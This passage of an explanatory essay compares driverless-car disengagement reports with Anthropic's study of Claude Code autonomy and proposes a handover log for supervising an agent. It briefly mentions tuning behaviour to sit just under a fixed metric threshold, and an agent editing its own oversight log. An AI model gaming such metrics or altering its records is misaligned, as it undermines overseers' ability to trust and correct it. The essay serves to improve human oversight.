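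Hard braking is more difficult to interpret, because a car that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing. The company must name the type of object that made the car brake, and the options include "no recognized object". Many reports with that answer would suggest frequent false alarms. The DMV dropped a draft requirement that companies applying to change a driverless permit explain the causes of each braking event, because collecting the explanations by hand would take too much work. A fixed threshold for hard braking may also tempt a company to tune its cars to brake just below it, even when they should brake harder.

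None of the four counts would include a car that moves when it should stay still, as Cruise's robotaxi did in October 2023, though companies must also file full crash reports. The counts leave out questions to remote staff, which are the closest equivalent to an agent's requests.

### How people supervise Claude Code

No regulator collects similar records for language-model agents. The best public data come from Anthropic, which sells such an agent. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines automatic approval, interruptions by users and questions from the agent in Claude Code. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default.

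New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

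That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more corrections. These users are also an unusual group. The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way had probably stopped long before reaching that number.

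The study's best-known result is about how often the agent asks questions, and accounts of it differ. In the main text, Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* makes the same comparison. The study's list of main findings, which Kostov reposted on a forum in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, states that on the most complex tasks the agent asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Both claims can be true. For example, if Claude Code asked in 5% of turns on simple tasks and 12% on complex ones, and users interrupted 5.5% of the complex turns, then 12% would be more than twice each of the other figures.

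The first comparison is more useful for judging self-diagnosis because it suggests that the agent responds to difficulty. But it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges. An agent that asked more questions on hard tasks, but always about the wrong things, would produce the same result.

The reasons for stopping help a little more. Claude grouped samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and the table shows the most common groups.

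| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or correct it | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
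| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

Many of these interruptions have nothing to do with a fault, like the routine disengagements that Waymo left out of its reports. A user who stops the agent to run a manual test is like a driver who takes the wheel because the motorway exit is coming up. Counting all interruptions as failures would repeat the problem with California's disengagement reports.

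Anthropic also reports that its own staff intervened less over time, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The drop alone could mean that the agent had improved or that people had stopped paying attention, since the testers who approved most of the planted commands would also have had a low intervention rate. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes improvement more likely. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so the evidence is not fully independent.

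### A log for an agent's handovers

Whoever sets up an agent's log can avoid most of these problems by deciding beforehand what counts as a handover and recording what happened after each one. The sample entry below comes from the shop's order migration.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Task, model version and rules in force | Move 120,000 orders to the new table. Model and rules unchanged since 1 May. |
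| Who raised the problem | The agent. (Other options: a fixed rule, the owner, or someone who found it later.) |
| Trigger | 310 orders have no currency. |
| Evidence | The database's count of empty currency fields, with the query that produced it. |
| Waiting time | Asked at 01:00, answered at 08:00. |
| What the agent did meanwhile | Cancelled the 06:00 switch, undid the open batch and copied the other orders. |
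| Human decision | "All in pounds. We only sold in Britain then." The owner took six minutes. |
| Outcome | The payment company's records confirmed 308 of the orders. Two were in euros, and the owner corrected them. |
| Missed faults found later | On 2 June a customer complained about a refund. Another 45 orders were marked as euros, but the customers had paid in pounds. The agent had copied them without asking. |

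The outcome and the missed faults take the most work to fill in, and the California reports and Anthropic's study lack both. Without the outcome, the log would show a sensible question and a quick answer, but not that the answer was wrong for two orders. The owner can use entries that include the outcome to estimate h, the chance that she catches a failure when the agent asks.

A missed fault raises no request, so the log may have no entry for it. The 45 mislabelled orders belong in the entry for this migration, but an error with no related request would need its own entry. Someone has to add it weeks later, so the log must accept additions without letting anyone overwrite the original text. The agent should not be able to edit the log at all. The agent's software can record the times, database counts and commands, as it does for handover messages.

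The shop also needs a count of each kind of action the agent took, the equivalent of miles by type of road. Ten questions in a week of address corrections mean something different from ten in a week of migrations. The owner shouldn't reward a drop in questions by itself, for the same reason that a test driver shouldn't aim for few disengagements.

Rare faults remain hard to measure. In the earlier example of 2,000 actions a week, the classifier missed a dangerous action about once every five weeks, or once in 10,000 actions. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the owner would have to check all 30,000 actions the agent takes in 15 weeks and find nothing wrong. Leaving out the 1,600 actions a week that only read data would cut this to 6,000, still far more than she will check by hand.

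The bookkeeper can roughly estimate how many faults remain undetected by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose that over a year her monthly checks find eight faults and customers report six, with four faults on both lists. She found four of the customers' six, or two thirds. If she finds two thirds of all faults, there are about 12 in total. The two lists together contain ten different faults, so about two remain undetected.

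Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The estimate of faults is too low if both methods tend to find the same ones. Neither the bookkeeper nor the customers would notice if the agent removed a column used only in a yearly report, so the estimated two would not include that kind of fault.
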